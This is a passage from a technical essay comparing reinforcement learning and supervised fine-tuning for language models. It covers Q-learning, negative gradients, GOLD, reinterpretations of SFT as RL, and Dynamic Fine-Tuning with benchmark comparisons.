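Importance weights can only change the emphasis among the trajectories in a log. Q-learning can find a trajectory that the log does not contain. It estimates $Q(s,a)$, the total reward that will follow if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts as well as possible afterwards. For each logged transition from $s$ to a next state $s'$ with reward $r$, the algorithm applies an update based on the Bellman equation:

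$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right],$$

where $\alpha$ is a step size. The term in brackets is the difference between the current estimate and a better-informed one, made up of the reward just received and the value of the best action in the next state. The behaviour policy may have taken some other action in $s'$, but the update uses the best one. This makes Q-learning off-policy without any ratio of probabilities.

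Consider a log with three paths. One goes from $s_2$ to $s_3$ and earns 10. One goes from $s_1$ to $s_4$ and earns 5. The third goes from $s_1$ through $s_2$ to $s_5$ and earns 0. Set $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ to 1, start every estimate at 0, and let each pass through the log use the estimates from the pass before:

| Action | Value after one pass | Value after two passes |
|---|---|---|
| $s_2 \to s_3$ | 10 | 10 |
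| $s_2 \to s_5$ | 0 | 0 |
| $s_1 \to s_4$ | 5 | 5 |
| $s_1 \to s_2$ | 0 | 10 |

After one pass, the step from $s_1$ to $s_2$ has an estimated value of 0, because the only logged path that included it earned nothing. On the second pass, the update uses the value of the best action at $s_2$, which is 10, and assigns it to the step from $s_1$ to $s_2$. An agent that follows the highest values then goes from $s_1$ to $s_2$ to $s_3$ and earns 10, although no logged path followed that whole route.

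Behaviour cloning cannot do the same. A policy cloned from all three paths goes from $s_1$ to $s_4$ or $s_2$ with equal probability, and from $s_2$ to $s_3$ or $s_5$ with equal probability. Its average reward from $s_1$ is $0.5 \times 5 + 0.5 \times (0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 0) = 5$. A policy cloned from only the best path starting at $s_1$ always goes to $s_4$ and also earns 5.

A policy gradient computed from the returns of the logged paths also fails. The only path in the log that goes from $s_1$ to $s_2$ has a reward of 0, and multiplying 0 by an importance weight still gives 0. If the agent could collect new data, it would find the better route the first time it went from $s_1$ to $s_2$ to $s_3$.

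Levine and colleagues suggest that robots could use offline RL this way. For example, data from cooking one soup with onions and meat and another with carrots and cucumbers may be enough for a robot to learn to cook a soup with onions and carrots. But the method depends on reasonable value estimates, which can be badly wrong for actions missing from the data.

### Why paths do not join in text

Joining worked because two paths passed through $s_2$. In text generation, the state is the whole prefix, so each state can be reached only from the same text without its last token. The logged answers to a prompt therefore form a tree, and once two answers differ in a token, they never reach the same state again, even if they continue with identical words. If the states in the example were prefixes, reaching $s_2$ from $s_1$ would give a different state from starting at $s_2$.

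On such a tree, Q-learning cannot join parts of different logged answers. Suppose each logged answer has a fixed score at the end, and the method considers only tokens that appear in the log. The value of a token after a prefix is then the highest score among the logged answers that start with that prefix and token. Following the highest values from the prompt leads to the best logged answer. Cloning that answer would produce the same result, so the advantage of 10 over 5 disappears.

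A neural network can recover some of it by generalising. Suppose one record answers the multiplication question with "7 times 7 is 49, and 7 more makes 54" and scores 0, while another answers "What is 49 plus 7?" with "56" and scores 1. A table would store a separate value for each text, but a network might treat the two unfinished sums alike. It could then assign a high value to the prefix that ends in "7 more makes", giving credit to the good first half of a bad answer. The algorithm does not guarantee this, and SFT can also benefit from the similarity between prefixes, since training on the second record may make an SFT model more likely to complete the first one correctly.

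Paths can also join when a model acts in an environment where the same situation can recur. For example, two different sequences of commands can leave a software project with the same files. If a method treats the files as the state, what happened after one sequence is evidence about what could follow the other. If it treats the full transcript as the state, the paths stay separate and the method again relies on generalisation.

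In language-model RL, PPO also uses value estimates to assign credit to individual tokens. It trains a second network, called a critic, to predict future reward at each token, so tokens in the same answer can have different advantages. GRPO has no critic. It scores a group of answers to the same prompt, compares each score with the group's average, and gives every token in an answer the same advantage. GRPO, the most popular RL algorithm for language models, therefore does very little credit assignment over time, and SFT does none.

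A critic may become more useful as data get older. *COPC* (2026) points out that importance weights correct how much a sampled token counts but not its advantage, which still depends on how the older model continued the text. The method separately corrects the critic's estimates, and its gains persist when rollouts are 64 steps stale.

### Learning from failures

With rewards of 0 and 1, wrong answers contribute nothing to the basic policy gradient, because their terms have a weight of 0. RL methods usually subtract a baseline from the reward, such as the average score of other answers to the same prompt, and the difference is called the advantage. In an example from Lambert's lecture, four answers score 0.8, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.5. Comparing each with the average of the other three gives advantages of +0.333, −0.333, +0.067 and −0.067. Training makes the last answer less likely even though its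 reward is positive.

A negative advantage lets a model learn from a wrong answer without a correct one to imitate. Suppose a model gives answers A, B and C probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. It writes A, which is wrong and gets an advantage of −0.5. A step of size 1 lowers A's logit by 0.15 and raises B's by 0.10 and C's by 0.05. This update doesn't show which alternative is right, since B's logit rises more than C's only because the model already gave B a higher probability.

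In *Q&A 3* (2026), Lambert calls these negative gradients a "huge difference" between the two kinds of training. RL learns from the model's own mistakes, which SFT "structurally cannot do". SFT on B would also lower A's logit, but it would do so whether or not A was wrong. SFT can still make limited use of mistakes. GLM-5's developers kept erroneous passages in their SFT data but excluded them from the loss, so the model learned to correct errors without learning to make them. This teaches the model what to do after a mistake but does not directly make the mistake less likely.

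For fresh rollouts, subtracting a baseline that does not depend on the sampled answer leaves the average update unchanged. Suppose a model writes the correct answer, "56", 25% of the time and "54" otherwise. If training uses only the correct answers, the average push on the logit of "56" is $0.25 \times 1 \times 0.75 = 0.1875$. With a baseline of 0.25, the correct answers contribute $0.25 \times 0.75 \times 0.75 \approx 0.141$ and the wrong ones contribute $0.75 \times (-0.25) \times (-0.25) \approx 0.047$, for the same total of 0.1875. The baseline makes the update less noisy in a small batch, but a very large batch would give the same step without it.

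This equality holds only if the answers came from the current model or the importance weights are exact. With uncorrected data from another policy, lowering the probability of failures changes the objective and can do harm. If the model already almost never writes a bad answer, making it even less likely has little benefit, and the update can disturb other behaviour through the shared weights. *DeepSeek-V3.2* states that a model benefits most from its own mistakes, and that failures from a very different policy can mislead or destabilise training. It therefore discards a stale answer if the answer has a negative advantage and the current policy differs too much on it from the policy that wrote it. It keeps stale answers with positive advantages.

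*CARM* (2026) tested whether successes and failures should be treated differently. Using its own measure of staleness on a model with 9 billion parameters, it compared discarding only stale failures with discarding all stale answers. Discarding all stale answers gave 75.63% on AIME problems and 50.58% on programming problems, against 60.28% and 42.22% for discarding only stale failures. This is one model and one measure, but it suggests that the danger comes from stale data generally, not only from negative gradients.

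Negative gradients are also imprecise. A failed answer may contain many good steps, and a method that gives all its tokens the same advantage penalises those steps too. In the example with three paths, the average reward from $s_1$ is 2.5, so the step to $s_2$ gets an advantage of −2.5 although it leads towards the best outcome. Length can make this worse. Hu and colleagues found that when every token counted equally, long failures outweighed short successes, and responses grew until 45.3% of them hit the length limit. They prevented this by averaging within each answer first, which gave every answer the same total weight.

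### GOLD, an early attempt on demonstrations

*Text Generation by Learning from Demonstrations* (Pang and He, 2020) applied off-policy RL to a fixed file of human-written texts without scores, the same kind of data that SFT uses. Its algorithm, GOLD, starts from a model trained with the ordinary likelihood loss. The file contained neither behaviour-policy probabilities nor rewards, so Pang and He had to supply both to use the policy-gradient formula.

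They did not know how likely the human writers had been to produce each text, so they treated all $N$ demonstrations as equally likely, with probability $1/N$. This makes the denominator of the importance weight a constant, which training can ignore. They also replaced the product of ratios with the ratio for the current token, because the product made training sensitive to its settings and slow to converge. What remains of the weight is the model's own probability for the stored token:

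$$\nabla_\theta J \approx \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{t} \pi_\theta(a^i_t \mid s^i_t)\, \hat{Q}(s^i_t, a^i_t)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a^i_t \mid s^i_t),$$

where $\hat{Q}$ is the reward from that token onward. Leaving the reward aside, this weight cuts SFT's push of 0.99 on a token with probability 0.01 to about 0.01, and its push of 0.5 on a token with probability 0.5 to 0.25. In practice, Pang and He tried minimum weights of up to 0.2 to reduce variance. The model concentrates on tokens it already finds plausible and mostly gives up on surprising ones, whether they are errors or new facts. Dynamic fine-tuning (DFT), a method from 2025, weights tokens in much the same way.

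Pang and He tried three rewards:

- The simplest gives 1 at the end of every demonstration and 0 to any other text. All the stored answers then have the same reward.
- Another gives each token the logarithm of its probability under the original likelihood-trained model. Added up, these are high only if every token in the sequence is likely.
- The last uses the probability itself instead of its logarithm, so a sequence can still earn a good total after one unlikely token.

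Unlike SFT, the two probability-based rewards give more weight to a token if the tokens after it, up to five steps ahead, are also likely. But these rewards come from a model trained on the same demonstrations, so they add no independent information about which texts are good.

In a task where models write a question about a passage, the standard likelihood-trained model scored 14.23 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human-written text. GOLD scored 14.96 with the constant reward, 15.93 with log-probabilities as rewards and 16.10 with probabilities. On news summaries, the standard model scored 17.10 on ROUGE-2, another overlap measure, and GOLD scored 17.16, 17.31 and 17.81 with the same three rewards. The constant reward is the same for every demonstration, so its gain of 0.73 BLEU comes from the weighting alone. On summaries the weighting added only 0.06 points, and nearly all of the improvement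 came from the probability-based rewards.

The gains also appeared with BART, a stronger pretrained model. Human judges preferred the question from GOLD in 38.0% of cases and the one from likelihood training in 28.5%, with the rest tied. However, training with GOLD made the model cover the data less well. In the original question-writing model, the probability-based reward raised perplexity on held-out human text from 29 to 158, meaning the model gave that text a lower probability. Pang and He accepted this because such tasks usually need one good output rather than a full range of possible ones.

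They also reported that GOLD's questions stayed good at longer lengths, while those from likelihood training got worse beyond 14 words. They attribute this to GOLD training on prefixes from the model's own distribution. The gradient above does not support that explanation, because every $s^i_t$ in it is a prefix from a human demonstration, and they write that the per-token weight keeps the behaviour policy's states. A more likely reason is that a model that avoids improbable tokens makes fewer mistakes that lead to further mistakes in later tokens.

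Pang and He argued that letting the model write its own answers during training had limited value for text, because no reward function was good at recognising good answers that differed from the reference. In their experiment, further on-policy training with BLEU as the reward raised GOLD's score only from 16.10 to 16.38. Their argument is now much weaker for mathematics and programming, where a program can check the result of an answer the model wrote itself.

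## Derivations that rewrite supervised fine-tuning as reinforcement learning

Several papers derive an RL formula from the SFT loss. Their algebra is correct, and some of the resulting methods beat ordinary SFT. How many of RL's properties each formula has depends on where its derivation gets the reward.

### The SFT step as an average over the model's own answers

*On the Generalization of SFT*, a paper from the ICLR 2026 conference, uses one line of algebra to rewrite the SFT step as an average over answers that the model writes itself. For a prompt $x$ with the stored answer $y^*$,

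$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \cdot \frac{r(y)}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}\right].$$

The left side is the SFT step, and the right side is an on-policy RL step. The model samples an answer and receives a reward $r(y)$ of 1 if it matches the stored answer exactly and 0 otherwise. The update then divides this reward by the answer's probability, which is unusual in on-policy RL.

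In the earlier example, the model gives answers A, B and C probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the file contains B. The model samples B one time in five, and each B is weighted by $1/0.2 = 5$. A and C get zero reward. The average update is therefore $0.2 \times 5 = 1$ times the step for B, which is the SFT step.

This derivation is exact for any model that gives the stored answer nonzero probability. Plain RL with the same exact-match reward would take a step for B only 0.2 times as large, so SFT takes larger steps than RL toward answers to which the model gives low probability.

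The same algebra also applies far outside language models. If an image classifier gives the correct label "cat" a probability of 0.2, we could sample labels from its predictions, give a reward of 1 for "cat" and 0 for anything else, and multiply the reward by five. On average, the resulting update would be the same as the ordinary training step. If this identity makes SFT a kind of RL, then nearly all maximum likelihood training is RL too, and the term no longer distinguishes RL from supervised learning.

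The weight is also the inverse of the importance weight in off-policy RL. It divides the data distribution's probability of an answer by the model's, so a weighted average over the model's answers equals an average over the demonstrator's. This cancels the on-policy sampling that the derivation introduced.

*InfoSFT* (2026) folds the weight into the reward, which gives SFT an effective reward of $1/q$ for a stored answer that the model writes with probability $q$. The expected reward is then $q \times 1/q = 1$ for every model. A model that writes the stored answer 20% of the time has the same expected reward as one that writes it 90% of the time, so RL has nothing to maximise. The formula gives the SFT step only if we hold $1/q$ fixed while $q$ changes.

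*On the Generalization of SFT* attributes excessively large gradients and unstable training to the $1/\pi$ weight, and *GFT* uses the phrase "gradient explosion". This diagnosis is doubtful. SFT never samples from the model during training, so it never draws a rare answer with a huge weight. When the probability of a token in the dataset falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, its weight grows from 100 to 10,000, but the size of the gradient on its logit grows only from 0.99 to 0.9999. Unlikely tokens do contribute much of the gradient in SFT, and that may well hurt, but each token's gradient with respect to the logits stays bounded.

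According to the paper, the rewriting "serves solely as a theoretical lens". Its method is still a small change to the ordinary SFT loss.

### A lower bound on expected reward

*Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning* (Qin and Springenberg, 2025) instead shows that SFT on curated data raises a lower bound on the reward that RL would maximise. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Su and colleagues, 2025) restates the result, which follows from a short calculation.

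Let $\mu$ be the policy that produced the candidate answers, and let $R(y)$ be 1 for good answers and 0 for the rest. With importance weights, the model's expected reward is

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\mu(y)}\, R(y)\right].$$

For any positive number $u$, $u \ge 1 + \log u$, with equality only at $u = 1$. Substituting the ratio for $u$ gives

$$J(\theta) \ge \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}\left[R(y) \log \pi_\theta(y)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}\left[R(y)\left(1 - \log \mu(y)\right)\right].$$

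The second term does not depend on the model. The first is the SFT objective on a dataset with the bad answers removed. Raising the likelihood of the good answers therefore raises a lower bound on the expected reward.

If there is one rewarded answer and $\mu$ generates it half the time, the bound is $0.5\,(1 + \log(\pi/0.5))$. The last column omits the constant term, as Zhu and colleagues do when they state the result.

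| Model's probability of the rewarded answer | Expected reward | Bound | Bound without the constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.305 | −1.151 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.042 | −0.805 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.500 | −0.347 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.794 | −0.053 |

The bound is exact where the model agrees with $\mu$ and loosens as the two diverge. At 0.1 it guarantees nothing, because it is no higher than zero and this reward is never negative. Dropping the constant doesn't change training, but the bound then never guarantees anything, because the logarithm of a probability is never above zero.

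Zhu and colleagues assume that the model writes only answers that $\mu$ could also have written. This is rarely strictly true, since a language model gives every possible text some probability. The violation matters little, however, because good answers outside $\mu$'s range only add reward that the bound leaves out. Rewards also cannot be negative, because multiplying the inequality by a negative number reverses it, so the bound cannot include penalties for bad answers.

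A more serious issue is that the meaning of the result depends on where $R$ came from. If graders or tests removed the failures, $R$ reflects their judgement and the result is informative about quality. Ordinary SFT has no such judgements, so the derivation assigns a reward of 1 to every response in the training data. If the data answers the multiplication question with "54", the result is a lower bound on the probability of writing "54".

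An extreme case shows what this does to the argument. Suppose nobody removed anything, and every answer that the demonstrators might give has a reward of 1. Any model that keeps to their repertoire then earns exactly 1, however badly it matches their proportions. The bound becomes

$$J(\theta) = 1 \ge 1 - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\mu \,\|\, \pi_\theta),$$

so SFT raises the floor under a quantity that never changes. All of the imitation happens in the gap between the bound and the reward. The lower bound is a good argument that SFT on selected data improves reward, but it adds little to the description of SFT on unselected data as imitation.

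Qin and Springenberg also use the bound to design a method, importance-weighted SFT (iw-SFT). It replaces $\mu$ in the inequality with a distribution $q$ that is closer to the current model, and weights each stored answer by $q/\mu$ to correct for the change. In the example, suppose the model gives the rewarded answer a probability of 0.2. Setting $q$ to 0.2 gives a weight of 0.4, and the bound becomes $0.5 \times 0.4 \times 1 = 0.2$, which is the exact expected reward. With the bound fully tightened, the SFT step shrinks from 0.5 to 0.2 times the gradient of the log-probability, which is the true policy gradient used in RL.

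For human-written data, $\mu$ is unknown, so a practical method has to approximate the weights. Qin and Springenberg report 66.7% on AIME 2024 and describe their variants as competitive with more advanced RL algorithms. They also extend the approach to data with quality scores, where the reward no longer has to be assumed.

### A constant advantage

Another derivation, used in *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* and *Distill Where You Fail*, keeps the dataset fixed and gives every token in it an advantage of 1, which turns the policy gradient into the SFT update. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) starts from reward-weighted training and reaches a similar result, with ordinary SFT as the case where every reward is +1 and the data source does not depend on the model.

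Describing SFT as reinforcement learning is accurate and useful at the level of software. A policy-gradient program will perform SFT if you give it demonstrations, turn off its importance weights, and set every advantage to 1.

But a constant 1 does not behave like an advantage. Advantages compare an answer with the model's own average, so they must average to zero over the answers the model would write. If B has probability 0.2 and an advantage of 1, the advantages of the other answers must average −0.25. Once B's probability reaches 0.9, they must average −9. No fixed reward between 0 and 1 produces such numbers. If B earns a reward of 1 and every other answer earns 0, B's advantage equals 1 minus its probability, so it falls from 0.8 to 0.1 as the model improves.

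In RL, a constant reward produces no expected gradient. If the model writes answers A, B and C in its usual proportions and each earns a reward of 1, their updates to the logits cancel exactly. The same happens off-policy with exact importance weights, provided the behaviour policy can produce every answer the model can. SFT learns from a constant reward only because it omits these weights. Its updates come from the difference between the training data and the model's own distribution, rather than from differences in reward as in RL.

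Wen, He and colleagues (2026), in *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning*, make the missing steps explicit. For tasks with answers that are right or wrong, let $p$ be the model's success rate on a question. The RL gradient then has two parts:

$$p \cdot (1-p) \cdot \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta \mid \text{correct}\right] \;-\; (1-p) \cdot p \cdot \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta \mid \text{wrong}\right].$$

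In the first term, $p$ is how often the model succeeds and $1-p$ is the advantage of a success. To get SFT, we replace $p$ with 1, because the dataset always supplies a correct answer, and use one stored answer in place of all the correct answers the model might write. We then drop the term for wrong answers and set the remaining $1-p$ to 1. Wen and colleagues say that the result, even with $1-p$ left in, is "not an algebraic identity", and call it a surrogate gradient.

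Their method restores the factor $1-p$ by having the model answer each question twice, estimating $p$ from the two results and scaling the SFT loss by $1-p$. Questions that the model already solves therefore contribute little to the loss. With Qwen3-1.7B, Alibaba's small open model, ordinary SFT lowered accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark from 56.4% to 52.2%, while the weighted version raised it to 57.4%. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, ordinary SFT lowered accuracy from 25.8% to 17.2%, while the weighted version raised it to 26.3%. Most of the benefit therefore came from avoiding the harm done by ordinary SFT. GRPO scored higher on both benchmarks, at 59.4% and 28.8%, using eight rollouts per question. The weighted version's improvement required observing the model's success rate, which is the part of RL that plain SFT lacks.

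*Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (PSFT) uses PPO's clipping. It keeps the advantage at 1 and clips the ratio between each stored token's probability under the current model and its probability under a recent copy of the model. The experiments use a clipping range of 0.28. The copy is updated during training, so the model can still change a lot, but in limited steps. The paper states that PSFT "is not a policy-gradient RL method" and that the clipped ratio works mainly as a regulariser.

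The researchers trained two models on long mathematical solutions and tested them on mathematics and on other subjects:

| Model and test | Before training | SFT | PSFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, mathematics | 37.98 | 47.99 | 46.98 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, other subjects | 59.85 | 57.90 | 61.26 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, mathematics | 20.11 | 36.80 | 35.93 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, other subjects | 52.70 | 50.49 | 59.25 |

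PSFT scored about one point lower than SFT in mathematics but higher on other tests. The largest difference was on IFEval, which tests instruction following. The Llama model's score fell from 78.10 to 33.45 after SFT, but only to 69.75 after PSFT. Running ordinary SFT before PSFT raised mathematics scores above those of SFT alone, but the Llama model's IFEval score then dropped to 33.08. PSFT's protection against this drop therefore seems to come from limiting the early updates. After further training with GRPO, the models that had started with PSFT scored about one point higher in mathematics and four to nine points higher on the other tests.

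These are good reasons to borrow PPO's clipping, but they are little evidence about whether SFT is RL, because limiting the size of updates makes sense for any kind of training.

### A reward inferred from the demonstrations

Inverse RL infers a reward that would explain a demonstrator's behaviour. If SFT did this implicitly, the trained model would contain a reward, which would answer the objection that SFT has none. Sun interprets SFT as inverse RL but classifies the problem as imitation learning, because the learner has no external reward.

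Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, prove a more specific result, which links SFT to an inverse RL method called inverse soft-Q learning. They treat the logit of each token as an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total reward to come, and define the value of a prefix as $V(s) = \log \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}$. The softmax function then gives $\log \pi(a \mid s) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$. If $s'$ is the prefix with token $a$ added, the reward for that token must be

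$$r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s').$$

Adding up these rewards over a whole answer makes the intermediate values cancel, because each prefix's value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. With the value after the end marker set to 0, what remains is

$$\sum_t r(s_t, a_t) = \log \pi(y \mid x) + V(x).$$

Inverse soft-Q learning subtracts $V(x)$ from this total for the demonstrations and maximises the difference, which is $\log \pi(y^* \mid x)$, the SFT objective. The result requires undiscounted rewards and no extra penalty on the reward function. It also relies on the fact that a prefix and a token determine the next prefix.

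The formula also shows a limitation of the recovered reward, which for complete answers to one prompt equals the answer's log-probability plus a constant. Suppose again that 45% of demonstrators write "54" and 40% write "56", and that SFT reproduces this mix. The recovered reward is then higher for "54" than for "56" by $\log(0.45/0.40) \approx 0.12$, whereas a program that checks the arithmetic would give "54" a reward of 0 and "56" a reward of 1. An observed reward like the program's can show that the demonstrators were wrong, but inferring a reward from their behaviour requires assuming that they mostly did what was good.

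The logits do not determine a unique reward for each token. Adding 5 to every logit after some prefix leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, and so the SFT loss too. But the reward for the prefix's last token falls by 5, and the reward for whichever token comes next rises by 5. This kind of change to the rewards is called potential-based shaping, and it does not affect which policy is best.

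Training on the recovered reward is therefore less promising than it sounds, because the best policy is the SFT model itself if there is a bonus for varied output, and otherwise one that always gives the SFT model's most likely answer.

Li, Vu and colleagues changed the reward before using it. They saved a copy of the model halfway through SFT and rewarded each token by how much its log-probability had risen between that copy and the finished model. When they changed a factor of 1.2 to 2.2 in a worked solution to a wage problem, the wrong digit received a visibly low reward. They then trained four models with RL, each on its own answers to the same 100,000 prompts used for SFT.

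GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred the result to the SFT model's answers in 55% to 67% of comparisons, depending on the model and the test. Scores on MT-Bench, which rates conversations from 1 to 10, rose by 0.22 to 0.46 points. When the researchers used the finished model's log-probabilities alone, without the halfway copy, the win rates fell to between 40% and 51%, and all four MT-Bench scores fell below those of the SFT models. One reason is that every additional token has a negative log-probability, so shorter answers tend to receive higher rewards.

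The reward that the theorem recovers thus did not help on its own. The gain came from comparing two stages of SFT and combining that comparison with rollouts from the model. This shows that later RL can use information from an SFT run, which can be true even if SFT itself is not RL.

### Dynamic fine-tuning

The rewriting with exact-match rewards led to the best-known method of this group. If SFT differs from RL by a factor of $1/\pi$, then multiplying the SFT loss by $\pi$ should remove the difference. This is Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), which *On the Generalization of SFT* introduced. For a whole answer, with the multiplier held constant during each step, the gradient becomes

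$$\pi_\theta(y^* \mid x)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x) = \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x).$$

At this level, DFT maximises the probability of the stored answer instead of its log-probability. This is RL in one sense, because that probability is the expected reward when only an exact match counts. It needs no rollouts because the reward's definition already specifies the one answer that succeeds. But the reward is a poor one, since a correct paraphrase gets zero reward.

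With one stored answer per prompt, the SFT objective and the average probability of a demonstrator's answer are both highest when the model gives that answer with probability 1. The two objectives have different optima when demonstrators disagree. If 70% write A, 20% write B and 10% write C, SFT trains the model to reproduce those shares, but the average probability is highest for a model that always writes A.

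*Self-Privileged Fine-Tuning* (Hu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows how DFT concentrates probability on the most common token after each prefix. If each round of training reaches its optimum before the loss weights change, each token's new probability is proportional to its old probability times its share in the data. If three tokens have shares of 70%, 20% and 10% and the model starts with matching probabilities, these become about 91%, 7% and 2% after one round, and 97%, 2% and 0.3% after two. In the limit, the most common token gets all the probability. Real training takes small steps rather than complete rounds, but the paper's measurements are consistent with this trend. DFT made the model much more confident than SFT did and moved it furthest from the original model.

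The derivation weights each answer by the probability of the whole answer, but DFT weights each token by that token's own probability. An answer of 1,000 tokens with a probability of 0.9 each has a probability of about $10^{-46}$, so training with the derived weights would barely change the model. The paper compared three weightings on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model pretrained heavily on mathematics, which averaged 15.92 on five mathematics benchmarks before training. Weighting by the probability of the whole answer gave an average of 15.75, weighting by the geometric mean of the token probabilities gave 17.21, and weighting each token by its own probability gave 31.58.

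Token-level DFT maximises the number of tokens the model would guess correctly if it always continued from the demonstrator's prefixes. This amounts to a one-step reward for matching the demonstrator's next token exactly at every prefix in the dataset. Compared with ordinary supervised fine-tuning, DFT changes the training signal but keeps the same prefixes. GOLD with a constant reward used almost the same weighting in 2020.

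For the main comparison, the researchers trained on 100,000 problems from NuminaMath, a collection of mathematics questions with worked solutions. The table gives average accuracy on the same five benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | SFT | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.92 | 18.01 | 31.58 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21.25 | 23.62 | 37.15 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 2.64 | 9.82 | 18.15 |
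| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 1.00 | 6.33 | 11.02 |

On competition problems, SFT sometimes lowered a model's score while DFT raised it. The smallest Qwen model scored 15.88 on OlympiadBench before training, 12.63 after SFT and 27.08 after DFT. DFT also helped with programming. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B scored 62.2 on the HumanEval benchmark before training, 54.9 after SFT and 67.7 after DFT.

Part of DFT's gain in mathematics may come from the sampling temperature used in the test. The researchers sampled at temperature 1, where unlikely tokens do more harm than at lower temperatures. DFT training concentrates probability on likely tokens, much as lowering the temperature does during sampling. An SFT model sampled at a low temperature would therefore be a useful comparison.

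After DFT, more of the training tokens had either very high or very low probabilities. The low-probability tokens were mostly connecting words, such as "the" and "let", and punctuation. Many continuations are equally good at these positions, so not learning the demonstrator's particular choice probably does little harm.

### Where DFT fails, and an anchored version

DFT gives little weight to unlikely tokens, which hurts accuracy when those tokens carry new facts. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions from real users, SFT raised accuracy from 31.24% to 36.62%, while DFT lowered it to 30.14%. *On the Generalization of SFT* reports this result as a limitation and recommends ordinary SFT for teaching facts.

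Zhu and colleagues found the same problem when they trained LLaMA-2-7B on multiple-choice medical questions. Before training, the model's average accuracy on three tests was 31.38.

| Training examples | SFT | SFT with KL penalty | DFT | Anchored SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 33.37 | 30.95 | 29.19 | 42.03 |
| 30,000 | 36.02 | 31.33 | 33.14 | 42.01 |
| 100,000 | 35.71 | 31.85 | 38.06 | 39.98 |

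DFT did worse than no training at 10,000 examples but overtook SFT at 100,000, so the failure was not permanent.

They attribute this to a feedback loop in which DFT gives more weight to answers to which the model already assigns high probability. This makes those answers even more likely, so the model learns from less and less of the data. They also prove that DFT gives a tighter lower bound on expected reward than SFT whenever the model's probabilities differ across the stored answers, but the medical results show that a tighter bound does not guarantee a better model.

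Anchored SFT keeps DFT's weights and adds a penalty for moving away from the original model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{anchored}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DFT}} + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_s\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid s) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s)\right)\right],$$

with $\lambda = 0.05$. Because the original model comes first in the divergence, the penalty is heavy when the new model drops a continuation that the original considered plausible. In medicine, the combination beat DFT at every size, and a KL penalty with ordinary SFT did not help. In mathematics, where Zhu and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B, anchoring mattered less. With 10,000 examples DFT averaged 27.77 and the anchored version 28.75, with 30,000 the order reversed at 27.66 and 27.18, and with 100,000 they scored 26.04 and 30.50.

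### Replications and simpler explanations

How well these methods work when other researchers test them depends on the set-up. In *Beyond Log Likelihood*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025) trained on NuminaMath with an objective that maximises token probability and is essentially DFT. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 14.97 before training, 17.00 after SFT and 32.75 after training with the probability objective, which closely matches the original DFT result.

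*GFT* reports much smaller differences on the same dataset. These are averages over six mathematics tests:

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 28.5 | 48.3 |
| SFT | 46.8 | 53.6 |
| PSFT | 43.9 | 53.7 |
| Anchored SFT | 43.6 | 58.5 |
| DFT | 49.7 | 56.8 |

In *GFT*, DFT still beats SFT, but by about 3 points, compared with about 13.5 in the original paper. These averages are not directly comparable, because the two sets of tests only partly overlap and *GFT* promotes a competing method. On general mathematics problems, though, the smaller model scored about the same with DFT in both papers (64.35 and 64.89), while with SFT it scored 60.66 in *GFT* and 43.76 in the original. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to be about how well ordinary SFT can do. The ranking of DFT and anchored SFT also depends on the model. Anchored SFT came last among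 the trained versions of the smaller model and first among those of the larger.

Li, Qiu and colleagues also tried a method that was not derived from RL. They kept the ordinary SFT loss but ignored every token to which the model gave a probability below 0.2. This scored 32.04 on the smaller Qwen model, almost as much as the probability objective. On the 7-billion-parameter version it scored 38.16, compared with 36.51 for the probability objective and 22.67 for SFT. For a token with probability 0.5, the thresholded loss gives the same gradient as SFT and twice that of DFT. Both successful methods mostly ignore low-probability tokens.

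To test when the approach should work, Li, Qiu and colleagues measured the average probability that a model gave to the training tokens before fine-tuning. It was about 0.8 for mathematics with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, about 0.5 for medical reasoning, and about 0.01 for puzzles with letters drawn from text characters. The probability objective clearly beat SFT in mathematics, tied with it in medicine and lost to it on the puzzles. If a model is already good at mathematics, the tokens in a solution that it gives low probability are often quirks of the writer's. But if a kind of puzzle was absent from the model's training data, nearly everything it needs to learn has low probability.

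*Data Difficulty and the Generalization--Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) found a similar pattern with synthetic data of controlled difficulty. DFT had a smaller gap between performance on training data and new data, and it could beat SFT when the examples were too hard for the amount of data available. But it had limited capacity to fit very complex data.

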